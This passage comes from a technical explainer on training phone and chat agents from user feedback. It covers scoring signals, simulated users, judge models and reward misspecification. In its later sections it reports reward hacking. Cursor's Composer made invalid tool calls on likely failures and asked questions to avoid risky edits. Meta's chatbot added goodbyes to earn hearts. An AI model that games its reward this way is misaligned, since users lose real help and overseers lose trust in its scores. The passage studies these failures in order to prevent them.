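A model that maximises this reward makes a suggestion only when the estimated chance that the user will accept it is at least 25%. Cursor did not need a separate model to predict acceptance, because Tab learned from the reward when to make no suggestion. Cursor took one and a half to two hours to roll out a checkpoint and collect the data for the next step.

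The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Tab had mainly learned to leave out suggestions users would reject. That's still useful because bad suggestions are distracting. A phone agent has to learn something similar to know when to stay silent through a recorded preamble.

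Phone agents get far less data than Tab, which handles over 400 million requests a day, with most users responding to a suggestion immediately. Sierra's contract with Guardian Life involves about 1 million calls a year, or roughly 2,700 a day. That would be plenty for learning which of two keys to press at one point in one menu, but a phone agent makes many different choices, some of them rarely. Retraining every five hours would mean very small batches, and waiting longer would mean training on older calls.

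### Learning from the next message

Scoring individual turns by what happens next is one way to get more training data from each conversation. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for personal AI agents. After each action, a judge model scores it +1, −1 or 0 several times based on the reply or result that follows, and the majority score becomes the reward. For example, a user who repeats a request is probably dissatisfied, while a passing software test suggests success.

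The next message may also contain a correction. If the user writes "you should have checked the file first", a score of −1 records the failure but not the advice. OpenClaw-RL has the judge turn the message into a short hint and adds it to the original request. Given this hint, the same model assigns new probabilities to each token of its earlier answer and to the likely alternatives. Training then moves the probabilities the model assigns without the hint towards those it assigned with the hint. The system trains on both scores and corrections because every judged turn has a score, while corrections are rarer but more detailed.

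A phone agent could also use both signals. If the menu plays an "I didn't understand" message, the agent's last action probably failed. A representative who explains that claims questions go to a different line is correcting the agent. But if a representative politely reads out the wrong claim, the agent gets neither signal.

Wang and colleagues tested the personal agents on simulated users. A language model played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with a preference that the opening message of a session didn't mention. The student wanted homework that didn't look AI-written, the teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and the teacher wanted friendly comments. The researchers counted how many sessions it took before the agent's first response satisfied the user three times in a row.

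| Average sessions needed | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL, score and correction | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Score only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Correction only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored memory) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored memory) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the two signals clearly helped. Compared with the memory systems, however, retraining was faster only when the three users shared a model. With separate models, the two approaches were equally fast, and writing a note takes less compute than a training run. The preferences were also easy to detect from the surface of the text, so learning to satisfy them is very different from learning to find a claims department. For instance, the grading had to run to at least 100 tokens, and the comments had to include phrases such as "well done!".

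The same researchers also trained agents to operate a computer through its screen, which is closer to website navigation. Adding scores for individual steps to the score for the final outcome raised the result from 0.31 to 0.33. They measured this on tasks from the training set, in an environment that could check the outcome, so the improvement doesn't show how the agent would do on unfamiliar sites.

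Studies with real people have used narrower tasks. *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (2022) covers 11 rounds of deployment in which people gave an agent instructions and reacted as it carried them out. The users knew that their feedback would train later versions. Because the conversations did not include correct answers, the researchers checked the agent's accuracy by hand after each round. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) has the model infer how well it did from the rest of the conversation, without explicit feedback. This worked in long deployments with real people, but the model became specialised in the study's one task.

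Retraining can also work with very few conversations if another model supplies the scores. Zhang (2025), in *Building Task Bots with Self-learning for Enhanced Adaptability, Extensibility, and Factuality*, used 30 real, unlabelled conversations to refine simple bots for tasks such as finding a restaurant. The refined bots beat the originals on all four tasks. Those bots started from small training sets, so they had more to gain than a current language model would.

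### Learning from a fixed set of conversations

Some research on learning from user conversations doesn't involve a live loop. For example, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), from Meta and Johns Hopkins University, used WildChat, an existing collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that 26.5% of user messages were further attempts at a request with some feedback attached, such as asking for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction, so a system that relies on praise alone will learn very little.

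RLHI has two versions. When a user gave feedback, the model used it to rewrite its earlier answer, and training made the rewrite more likely relative to the original. Without feedback, the model wrote 64 candidate answers, and a separate reward model ranked them using a summary of that user's preferences. Training then favoured the highest-ranked answer over the lowest.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, the second version won 77.9% of comparisons after adjustment for answer length. The first raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%, but that experiment used simulated users who pointed out mistakes in maths solutions.

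None of this shows what would happen if the improved model went back to its users and learned from their new reactions. The training data also wasn't on-policy in the usual sense. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, Jin and colleagues kept the users' messages and had Llama, the model they were training, write new answers to fit around them, so the users' complaints were about answers Llama never gave. With heavy filtering, the method still helped, which is encouraging for companies with large archives of old calls.

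### Training notes into the weights

Companies can combine notes with retraining by training a model to behave as if the notes were in its prompt. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage method for this. First, the model writes lessons from its past attempts, as in the memory systems for web agents. Then a copy of the model without the lessons produces an answer, and training adjusts its token probabilities to match those of a copy with the lessons in its prompt. After enough training, the model no longer needs the lessons in its prompt. The company deploys it, collects new attempts and starts another round.

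The researchers tested the method on two small text games without telling the models the rules. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes. A small model succeeded in 7.3% of games on its own, 23.8% with its lessons in the prompt, and 31.1% after training on them. Training on lessons from a larger model helped less, raising the success rate to 22.7%, perhaps because those lessons described strategies that the small model couldn't carry out.

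In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing a box to a target, putting lessons in the prompt raised success from 7.5% to 18.2%, and training on them raised it to 21.4%. Raw records of past games raised it to only 10.9% in the prompt and 7.8% after training. The earlier finding that raw records hold up better than condensed ones applied when models kept rewriting their old lessons. Dong and colleagues only add new lessons to the end of the list, so the two results need not conflict.

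On-policy data mattered here too. The model did worse at Frozen Lake when the researchers trained it on answers written by the copy that could see the lessons, and it also became worse at following unrelated instructions. Training the model on its own answers largely avoided that loss.

Dong and colleagues call their method reward-free because nobody scores the attempts. But the games still report whether a move was legal, hit a wall, ended in a hole or reached the goal. A phone menu gives some similar feedback when it rejects an ID number, but the insurer won't tell the agent at the end of the call that it wrote down the wrong claim status. Without a score, the method also has no direct way to reject a false lesson before training it into the weights.

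### Real callers or simulated ones

A company can also use its call records to build a practice environment, so that the model learns outside live service. PolyAI, which makes voice agents for customer service, does this for its language model, Raven. Henderson's *Reinforcement fine-tuning for voice agents* explains that the company trains a user simulator on logs of real calls, with personal information removed, and then sets each simulated caller's goal, attitude, style of speaking and profile. Raven holds full conversations with these callers and receives a reward based on how each one went as a whole, including whether the caller got what they wanted.

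Many of PolyAI's core team met in the Cambridge laboratory of Steve Young, who worked with Su and colleagues on the restaurant phone line. Henderson describes simulated conversations as a first step and lists real-time learning among the next steps. He doesn't report how much the simulated training improved Raven.

Success is easier to judge in simulation than in live conversations because the company chooses each simulated caller's goal. The company can also create rare situations on demand and repeat them exactly. A live agent wastes callers' time when it experiments with a worse option, and simulation avoids this.

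The best argument for live data is that simulated users don't behave like real ones. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on τ-bench, a benchmark where an agent handles customer requests for an airline and a shop. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 tasks, then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

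The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most general-purpose simulators made the agent look better than it was. People wrote short messages in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15.3%, compared with 49.0%. Simulated customers also tended to give names and order numbers at the start, while a person might first say only that they need help with a return.

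An agent that practises on unrealistic simulated customers may never learn to ask for a missing order number or to recover after annoying someone. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating users realistically, and four models built specifically to imitate users didn't close the gap with real people. In a small trial, Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulator's instructions to reflect what they had learned about real people. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall realism score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. When they scored one group of people against another, the result was 92.7.

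The case for training on live conversations isn't conclusive. Zhou and colleagues studied testing rather than training, so they didn't show that an agent trained on live users ends up better than one trained on simulated users. Their participants were also playing a role, and real customers with their own money at stake may behave differently. PolyAI's simulator learned from real calls and can play an uncooperative caller, which may make it more realistic than a general-purpose model following instructions, though PolyAI hasn't published a comparison.

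For an agent that phones insurers, the value of live data also depends on the part of the call. Jackson and colleagues observe that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it, and a phone menu is a computer system. A company could rebuild an insurer's menu from recordings and let the agent practise on the copy, as long as someone updates it when the real menu changes. The human representative is much harder to simulate, so live calls are likely to be most valuable for that part of the conversation.

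## How a conversation is scored as a success or a failure

Suppose the claims agent reaches a representative, writes down "paid" and hangs up. Before a company can train on that call, it needs a way to score the call and record the score as a reward.

| Source of the score | What it draws on | When it arrives | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified record | Data about the result itself | Seconds to weeks later | The facts change before anyone checks; many tasks leave no record |
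| Explicit rating | What the user noticed | Soon, but usually never | Few people rate; ratings favour a pleasant tone |
| User's words | What the user noticed and mentioned | Usually the next message | Politeness, sarcasm, praise for the wrong thing |
| User's next action | Leaving, repeating the request, coming back | Seconds to days later | Satisfied and defeated users both leave |
| Agent's own judgement | Its record of the attempt | Immediately | It repeats the mistake it made during the task |
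| Another model's judgement | The transcript, or part of it | Immediately | Misreadings; no access to facts outside the transcript |

### Records and ratings

A verified record comes closest to the true outcome because it doesn't depend on anyone's impression. On a shopping site, the order log immediately shows what the agent bought. For the claims call, the record might be the insurer's payment notice, which could reach the clinic weeks later, after the model has been updated many times. A late record can also make a correct answer look wrong, for example if the claim was pending on the day of the call but the insurer has paid it by the time someone checks.

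Ratings are quicker but rare. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained on the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. Hearts are most common in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

Han and colleagues labelled replies that received a heart 1 and all others 0, then trained a reward model to predict hearts. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live A/B tests. But it gave lower scores to some replies that rightly refused a request, because users seldom give refusals a heart.

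When the researchers gave this score a large weight in training, users left 28% more hearts in an A/B test. If the starting rate was near 0.1%, that is about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone, and the scores for helpfulness and safety fell. So the recorded reward can predict ratings almost perfectly and still be a poor measure of whether the agent did its job.

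### What users say

Most feedback comes as ordinary messages. In the WildChat conversations that Jin and colleagues analysed, 83% of messages after the fifth turn were further attempts by users that included some feedback. Models can learn a lot from this feedback if they can identify it.

For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) hand-labelled 109 real conversations and asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback in them. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Two human annotators agreed fairly well, so the task was feasible. A newer model would presumably make fewer errors.

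Liu and colleagues found that users tended to thank the model when it answered an improper request instead of refusing. Some praised it as part of a *jailbreak*, an attempt to get a model to break its safety rules. Labeling these messages as positive would be accurate, but training on them would still make the model worse.

The researchers then trained two models to favour replies that users had praised and avoid those they had complained about. With WildChat data, one model's score on a benchmark of difficult requests fell from 26.0 to 24.3, while the other's rose from −19.0 to 11.7. The researchers also had a stronger model rewrite the replies that drew complaints. Training on these rewrites worked much better, but on the difficult requests, rewrites of randomly chosen replies helped even more. Most of the gain apparently came from the stronger model, and little from knowing where users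 had complained.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, got better results without sorting messages into praise and complaint. Their method resembles OpenClaw-RL's use of corrections, except that the user's message goes in directly. For each token *y* of an answer to the conversation *x*, the model computes its probability again with the user's follow-up *o* in view. The score for the token is

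*A* = log [π(*y* | *x*, *o*) / π(*y* | *x*)].

In one example, a user asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, and the model answers "YES, water is wet." The user complains that it should have said only yes or no. Given the complaint, the model assigns the extra words a lower probability, so their score is negative and training suppresses them.

After training on 14,000 real conversations, an 8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following exact instructions. A smaller model gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard maths and coding prompts. These results are decent evidence that real users' reactions contain useful information, but like the RLHI results, they come from a single round of training on old logs.

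Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, under idealised assumptions, the score for a whole answer equals *r*(*x*, *y*) − log *Z*(*x*, *y*), where *y* is the whole answer, *r* is how much this user values it, and *Z* is a normalising term. Even in the ideal case, the method learns what the user would approve of, which matches the true outcome only when the user can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

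### What users do next

Users' actions seem harder to fake than their words, and companies already use them to decide whether a conversation counts as resolved. Intercom, which makes the customer-service agent Fin, charges $1.99 for each resolved phone call. A call counts as resolved if the caller asks a question, gets at least one answer and then disconnects "for any reason". Intercom doesn't charge if the caller asks for a person.

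Sher's *Fin AI Agent reporting* lists four ways Intercom records the end of a text conversation. The customer gave positive feedback (confirmed resolved), left without complaining or asking for a person (assumed resolved), went to a member of staff (escalated), or left before Fin gave an answer (abandoned). According to Fin's pricing page, "Ok thanks" is enough to confirm a resolution, and a resolution is assumed after 24 hours of silence. The page also states that a conversation counts as resolved if a frustrated customer simply leaves, although Fin hands the conversation to staff without charge if it detects the frustration. Another vendor, SparrowDesk (2026), treats "Thank you" as confirmation if nothing follows for 24 hours.

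The companies use these rules for billing and reporting, and none describes them as training rewards. "No further request" is useful for billing because both sides can check it. If it were used as a reward, an agent would score the same for solving the problem as for frustrating the caller into giving up.

A conversation may be recorded as resolved even though the user did not choose to leave it. In a 2025 post on Intercom's forum, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a customer with the username bosbeest complained about conversations in which staff noticed a wrong answer from Fin and stepped in with the right one. The system recorded an assumed resolution because the user had not yet asked for a person. This is one customer's account, but it fits Intercom's published rule for conversations that staff join. A model trained on such a record would learn from the wrong answer as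 though it had worked.

Checking whether the customer comes back catches some false successes. Fin cancels a resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation, even in a later billing period. But a customer may phone instead, and a poster on the same forum asked in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026) whether anyone links such calls to the earlier conversation.

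A second call doesn't prove that the first one failed. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) models call centres for SNAP, the US food-aid programme. Callers return after giving up in the queue, but they also return after successful calls, because they have to renew their benefits regularly. Scoring every repeat call as a failure would penalise good service to people who rang again for a routine reason.

### Models as judges

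Using a model to score conversations is appealing because it can score all of them at once. The agent can also judge itself, as in ReasoningBank, but an agent that wrote down the wrong claim number will use the same wrong number when it reviews the call.

Using a separate model as the judge avoids some of the mistakes that an agent and its judge would otherwise share, and companies use such judges to score conversations when users leave no feedback. According to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, the company waits for 72 hours of inactivity, then has an AI evaluate conversations that received no feedback. The AI can judge whether the answer was relevant, but it can't tell from the transcript alone whether a refund reached the customer's account.

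Who runs the judge matters too. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* points out that most vendors use their own AI to grade their agent, which is a conflict of interest when the grade determines what the customer pays. Fin is promoting a rival scoring method, but the criticism is fair and also applies to Fin.

### The users who leave no score

Every source that depends on the user has a selection problem, because the people who react differ from those who don't. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) states the problem by separating two variables that a log mixes together. *Y*\* is 1 if the user was satisfied with the answer, and *T* is 1 if the user does anything to show it. A positive signal, such as copying the answer, appears in the log only when both are 1:

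*Y* = *Y*\* × *T*.

A zero may therefore mean that the user disliked the answer, or liked it and moved on. This ambiguity would do little harm if satisfied users were equally likely to react in every situation. The log would contain too few positives, but better behaviour would still get more positives than worse behaviour.

Take the two keys in the claims example, with success rates of 75% for 0 and 60% for 2. Suppose clinic staff can spot a correct status and click thumbs-up after 10% of the correct results that came from pressing 0. Pressing 2 reaches a department that also gives a reference number, which staff like, so they click after 20% of its correct results. The recorded success rates are

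0.75 × 0.10 = 7.5% for pressing 0, and 0.60 × 0.20 = 12% for pressing 2.

An agent trained on these scores would learn to press 2. Collecting more calls would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

If the company knew how often satisfied staff click in each case, it could divide by those rates and recover the 75% and 60%. But to learn those rates, it has to know which of the users who didn't click were satisfied. It is more practical to choose some calls at random and check the claim status with the insurer again. Each check takes another phone call, but the sample no longer depends on who chose to click.

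Discarding conversations in which the user never replied doesn't solve the problem, because the model then learns nothing from people who got exactly what they wanted or gave up at once. Kleine Buening and colleagues had to drop around 6,000 of about 20,000 conversations because their method needs a reply to learn from.

### Learning from a judge every night

Most of these studies cover only one or a few rounds of training. Over many rounds, a scoring error can affect the model that produces the next day's attempts. Kongsilp (2026) studied this in *Learning through Discernment* with 127 simulated deployments, some lasting a simulated year.

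Most experiments used a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day, the agent attempted 30 requests, such as finding men's loafers in a given size for under $60. A judge then chose which attempts to learn from, and overnight training made the model more likely to repeat them. The training changed only an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights attached to the fixed model. Regular tests on 50 other requests measured how well the agent's purchases matched what the shopper wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100.

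When the judge used the true outcome, the average score rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and was 63 on day 14. Without training, the average score was 14.

When the model judged its own attempts, it learned almost as fast at first, reaching 55 by day 7, but it fell to 27 a week later. Letting the model read the shopper's reaction before judging didn't help, as those runs fell from 45 to 23 over the same week. All nine self-judging runs that finished ended below their day 7 results.

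Kongsilp then continued five runs for 365 days in which the agent judged its own success and could also read the shopper's reaction. Their average peaked at 52 around day 6, was back to its starting level of 15 by day 14, and ended the year at 5, with three of the five runs at 0. The only year-long run trained on true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 after its initial rise. New practice requests ran out after about 227 days, so both kinds of run then repeated old ones. In separate two-week runs, changing the adapter to protect earlier learning didn't prevent the decline.

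Before training, the agent bought something in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After two weeks of learning from true outcomes, it bought something in 99% of them, but its purchases matched the requests slightly less well (63 out of 100, down from 67). Nearly all the improvement came from learning to press "Buy Now", and runs that collapsed had mostly stopped buying. This skill is very basic, so it may be unusually easy to gain and to lose.

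A difference in procedure could also explain part of the gap. If any judge other than the true outcome rejected an attempt, the agent got a second try, and training included pairs of failed and successful attempts.

### Polite failures

Kongsilp also built a separate model to classify the shopper's reaction. It took the request and the reaction as input, but not the agent's actions, and it didn't change during a run. This worked reasonably well with a simulated shopper who reacted in a few fixed sentences. Four of five runs scored between 34 and 59 on day 14, after learning from no more than seven attempts each.

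The next simulated shopper behaved more like a person and sometimes gave up politely. In one case, the agent had bought nothing, and the shopper replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" A retrained version of the classifier scored the conversation as a complete success with 92% confidence.

Three of the five runs with that classifier fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each of the three had learned from at least one such polite goodbye, and none from more than three. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the 62 reached by the runs that learned from true outcomes.

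Kongsilp's stricter version of the classifier first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm, silence and "I guess that'll do" don't qualify. It then classifies only the clear verdicts as good or bad. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and goodbyes as success, compared with 15.8% for the previous version, but it also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59% instead of 70%.

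Four of the five runs with the stricter classifier scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, not far below the 63 from true outcomes. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite goodbye on its first night. The other four fell to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60, when they were no better than self-judging runs.

It isn't clear why these runs' gains faded, because failed attempts made up at most 10% of what they learned from. These runs had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the runs with true outcomes, but some earlier runs had held their gains for two weeks with even fewer. Limiting a true-outcome run to two lessons a day would show whether having too few lessons caused the fading, but Kongsilp hasn't yet done this.

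The test of the stricter classifier also wasn't fully independent, because the labelling guide contained an example almost identical to the goodbye that had caused the earlier trouble. Using a larger model doesn't by itself solve the problem. The larger language model that labelled the training data had written some politely unhappy reactions itself, and it labelled half of them as approval.

Across 97 two-week WebShop runs, the share of failures among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score. This correlation exaggerates the effect of learning from failures, because an agent that has collapsed can produce only failures to learn from. The first night is a better test because every run starts from about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a reaction classifier, seven learned from a failure that night. Six of those seven collapsed, and none of the other 13 did.

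A few false successes did much more damage here than judging errors did in ReasoningBank, where a capable model can ignore the notes or override them with its own knowledge. Kongsilp trained a tiny model's weights on as few as one example a night. If a company trained a larger model on thousands of calls at a time, a single mistake would matter less, but a classifier that counted every polite goodbye as a success would still skew the training.

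### When the customer can't see the result

The simulated shopper always knew whether the purchase was right. To remove that advantage, Kongsilp moved the agents to τ²-bench, where they serve airline, retail and telecom customers. Success depends on the final state of a database, but the customer, played by another language model, sees only the conversation.

Before any training, the stricter classifier labeled the outcomes of 292 of these conversations. It marked 34 as successes, but 20 of those had failed. On the airline tasks, it marked 30% of the failures as successes, but only 6% of the actual successes. One likely reason is that the agent should refuse some airline requests, and customers rarely thank an agent for refusing.

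The classifier had labeled these customers' reactions correctly. In one later conversation, a customer asked the agent to cancel all of their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said "That is all I needed." The thanks were sincere because the customer believed the flights were cancelled. Classifying reactions more accurately would not have caught this error, because users can react only to what they could know.

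During 30 days of training, only 20% of the conversations the classifier accepted had actually succeeded. The table gives the share of exam tasks completed on the first and last days, averaged over three runs.

| Model and judge | Airline (%) | Retail (%) | Telecom, never practised (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, customer's reaction | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 |
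| 0.6 billion parameters, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 |
| 0.6 billion parameters, customer's reaction | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 |

For the larger model, learning from reactions cut the overall score from 23% to 4%. The difference was by far the clearest on the airline tasks, where runs that learned from true outcomes ended at 35% and runs that learned from reactions ended at 2%. The smaller model's score didn't collapse in the same way, apparently because it learned from so few conversations.

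With only three runs of each kind, most other differences are uncertain. The overall gap between the larger model's two judges on day 30, 13% against 4%, could be chance (p = 0.12). Kongsilp treats changes of less than about ten points in any one column as noise and ran no agents without training for comparison. All the evidence on nightly learning comes from one preprint, which used simulated users and models far smaller than a company would probably put on a phone line. But the point about what users can know doesn't depend on the size of the model, and the real-user studies also found undeserved praise for replies.

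A claims call is closer to τ²-bench than to WebShop. The clinic's staff see "paid" in their own system and have no reason to doubt it. If it is wrong, they may find out only when the money doesn't arrive or when someone calls the insurer about the same claim again.

Kongsilp suggests learning from consequences such as a returned item or a cancelled booking. These consequences arrive late and have their own biases, but they can reveal errors the customer couldn't see at the time.

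Scoring conversations accurately didn't guarantee improvement either. The runs that used true outcomes on τ²-bench trained only on real successes, yet the larger model's overall score fell from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of its training examples came from airline tasks, because it succeeded at those most often. Its airline score rose slightly, while its score on telecom, which it never trained on, fell sharply. Telecom scores fell in all six true-outcome runs across the two model sizes.

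A phone agent could develop the same imbalance. It will succeed most often with insurers whose menus are simple, so a company that trains it on every verified success will train it mostly on calls to those insurers. Kongsilp proposes giving each kind of task a fairer share of the training examples but hasn't tested whether this would prevent the loss.

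## What the agent learns when the score is wrong

No company scores every call correctly. Errors that fall evenly on everything the agent does mostly slow its learning, but errors that favour one kind of behaviour can lead the agent to do more of it even when it is worse.

### The same number of errors, opposite results

In the claims example, the true success rates are 75% for pressing 0 and 60% for pressing 2. Suppose the scoring system records every real success correctly but also records about 31% of failed calls as successes, whichever key the agent pressed. The recorded success rates become 82.7% for pressing 0 and 72.3% for pressing 2. Pressing 0 still looks better, but the gap shrinks from 15 points to 10.4, so each update moves the policy less.

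Now suppose all the errors come from one key. In 20% of the calls where the agent presses 2, it reaches a clerk who reads out the status of the wrong claim. The agent writes that status down, and the system logs a success. The recorded success rate for pressing 2 is now 60% + 20% = 80%, while the rate for pressing 0 stays at 75%.

If the agent starts by pressing each key half the time, the average recorded reward is 0.775. Pressing 0 scores 0.025 below that and pressing 2 scores 0.025 above it, so the slope is

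0.5 × (−0.025) × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.025 × (−0.5) = −0.0125.

With the same step size of 4 as before, θ falls by 0.05 and the probability of pressing 0 drops from 0.5 to 0.488.

| Score the agent learns from | Recorded rate, key 0 | Recorded rate, key 2 | Probability of pressing 0 after one update | After many updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 75% | 60% | 0.537 | Above 0.9 after 22 |
| False successes on both keys | 82.7% | 72.3% | 0.526 | Above 0.9 after 32 |
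| False successes on key 2 only | 75% | 80% | 0.488 | Below 0.1 after 66 |

Both faulty scoring systems start out wrong about 10% of calls, so a company that checked only their overall accuracy couldn't tell them apart. It would have to check the accuracy for each key, and keep checking, because the second system gets worse as the agent learns. Once the agent nearly always presses 2, about 20% of scores are wrong. By then the recorded success rate has risen from 77.5% to nearly 80%, while the true rate has fallen from 67.5% to nearly 60%.

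This is an example of *reward misspecification*, in which the recorded reward ranks behaviours differently from the true outcome. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the recorded reward without improving the true outcome. The claims agent can do this without any intent to cheat, because it repeats what scored well and cannot tell that the clerk read out the wrong claim. The error does have to be large enough to change the ranking. If pressing 2 produced false successes in fewer than 15% of calls, pressing 0 would still have the higher recorded rate, and the agent would still learn to prefer it, but more slowly.

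*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much scoring error this kind of learning can tolerate. It summarises a scoring system in one number, *J*, the share of correct answers the system passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. A perfect system has *J* = 1 and a coin toss has *J* = 0. In the paper's mathematical model, training moves toward the right answer whenever *J* is above zero, and scoring errors only slow it down. At *J* = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with perfect scoring. Below zero, training makes performance steadily worse. When the researchers trained a small model to write Python and deliberately corrupted its scores, performance switched from improving to declining around *J* = 0, as predicted.

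Both faulty systems in the claims example start with *J* = 0.69, but with one of them the agent learns to press the wrong key. The analysis by Rad and colleagues assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, but here half of the failures with key 2 pass and none with key 0 do.

Models can learn despite many scoring errors if the errors are random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a coding experiment that varied how often the scoring system rejected correct programs and accepted wrong ones. The model's best score on unit tests was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.869 at 30% and 0.851 at 40%. At 50%, where the scores carry no information about correctness, it was 0.781. Most of these figures are the peak of a single run, so small differences between them mean little. But a company whose scoring errors don't depend on what the agent did can probably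 use a fairly inaccurate scoring system.

### Two ways to escape a bad score

Scoring errors in a live product are rarely spread evenly. Jackson and colleagues describe two occasions when Composer, Cursor's coding agent, learned to avoid a bad score instead of doing better work.

Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so those attempts could never earn a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

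Discarding an attempt can change what the agent learns, as a hypothetical example with the claims agent shows. Suppose the agent succeeds in only 30% of its calls to one difficult insurer, and the company compares each call with the average reward across all insurers, which is 0.675. An honest attempt then scores 0.30 − 0.675 = −0.375 on average, so training makes such attempts less likely. If the agent hangs up early and the company discards the call, the call contributes 0, so hanging up scores better than trying. If the company instead counts the dropped call as a failure, it contributes −0.675, and trying scores better. Cursor fixed its problem the same way and now includes broken tool calls as negative examples.

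The other case was harder to fix. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward kept the incentive to ask in place however rarely Composer edited. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, which would otherwise have dropped steeply. Cursor hasn't published the new formula.

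Cursor's autocomplete model, Tab, can also avoid a penalty by making no suggestion, but Cursor wanted Tab to make fewer suggestions. With Composer, simply penalising questions would have encouraged the over-eager edits Cursor was also trying to prevent. A phone agent rewarded only for the accuracy of the statuses it reported could likewise avoid penalties by reporting fewer of them and scheduling callbacks whenever a call looked difficult.

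### Goodbyes that earned hearts

Composer's problems came from gaps in how Cursor calculated the reward. Meta had a different problem when it trained a chatbot to earn more heart reactions, because its reward predicted hearts very well. Han and colleagues trained models on a combination of three scores, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varying the weight on predicted hearts. They then compared the models on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

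| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave hearts as they sign off, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one in the training data. The models learned to say goodbye more often, even though the goodbye didn't cause the heart. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the larger weight sometimes answered gibberish with repeated farewells.

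Han and colleagues classed the version with the smaller weight as free of visible reward hacking. That seems generous, because its use of "bye" nearly tripled, and in one sample it answered a greeting by telling the user that it had been nice chatting. Its gain in hearts is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7% to 18.7%.

On the A/B test alone, the version with the larger weight looked better, because the test measured the same reaction the model was trained to produce. The researchers found the goodbyes by reading replies and counting phrases. Their practical remedy was to try several weights and keep the hearts from counting too much. They also suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply scores well for helpfulness, but they didn't test this.

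Callers tend to thank a phone agent at the end of a call. An agent rewarded for thanks could learn to end calls early, before asking about the second drug on the patient's list.

### Why more training can make things worse

In the claims example, the reward is misleading from the first update. More often, a flawed reward is a reasonable guide at first and becomes a poor one as training continues. Early on, the easiest way to score higher is usually to do the job better. Later, the remaining gains come increasingly from cases where the score is wrong.

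Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this in an artificial setting where they could always see the true reward. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models to predict which of two answers the gold model scored higher. They then trained a language model to raise the proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

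The gold score rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. The researchers fitted the gold score with the formula

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*),

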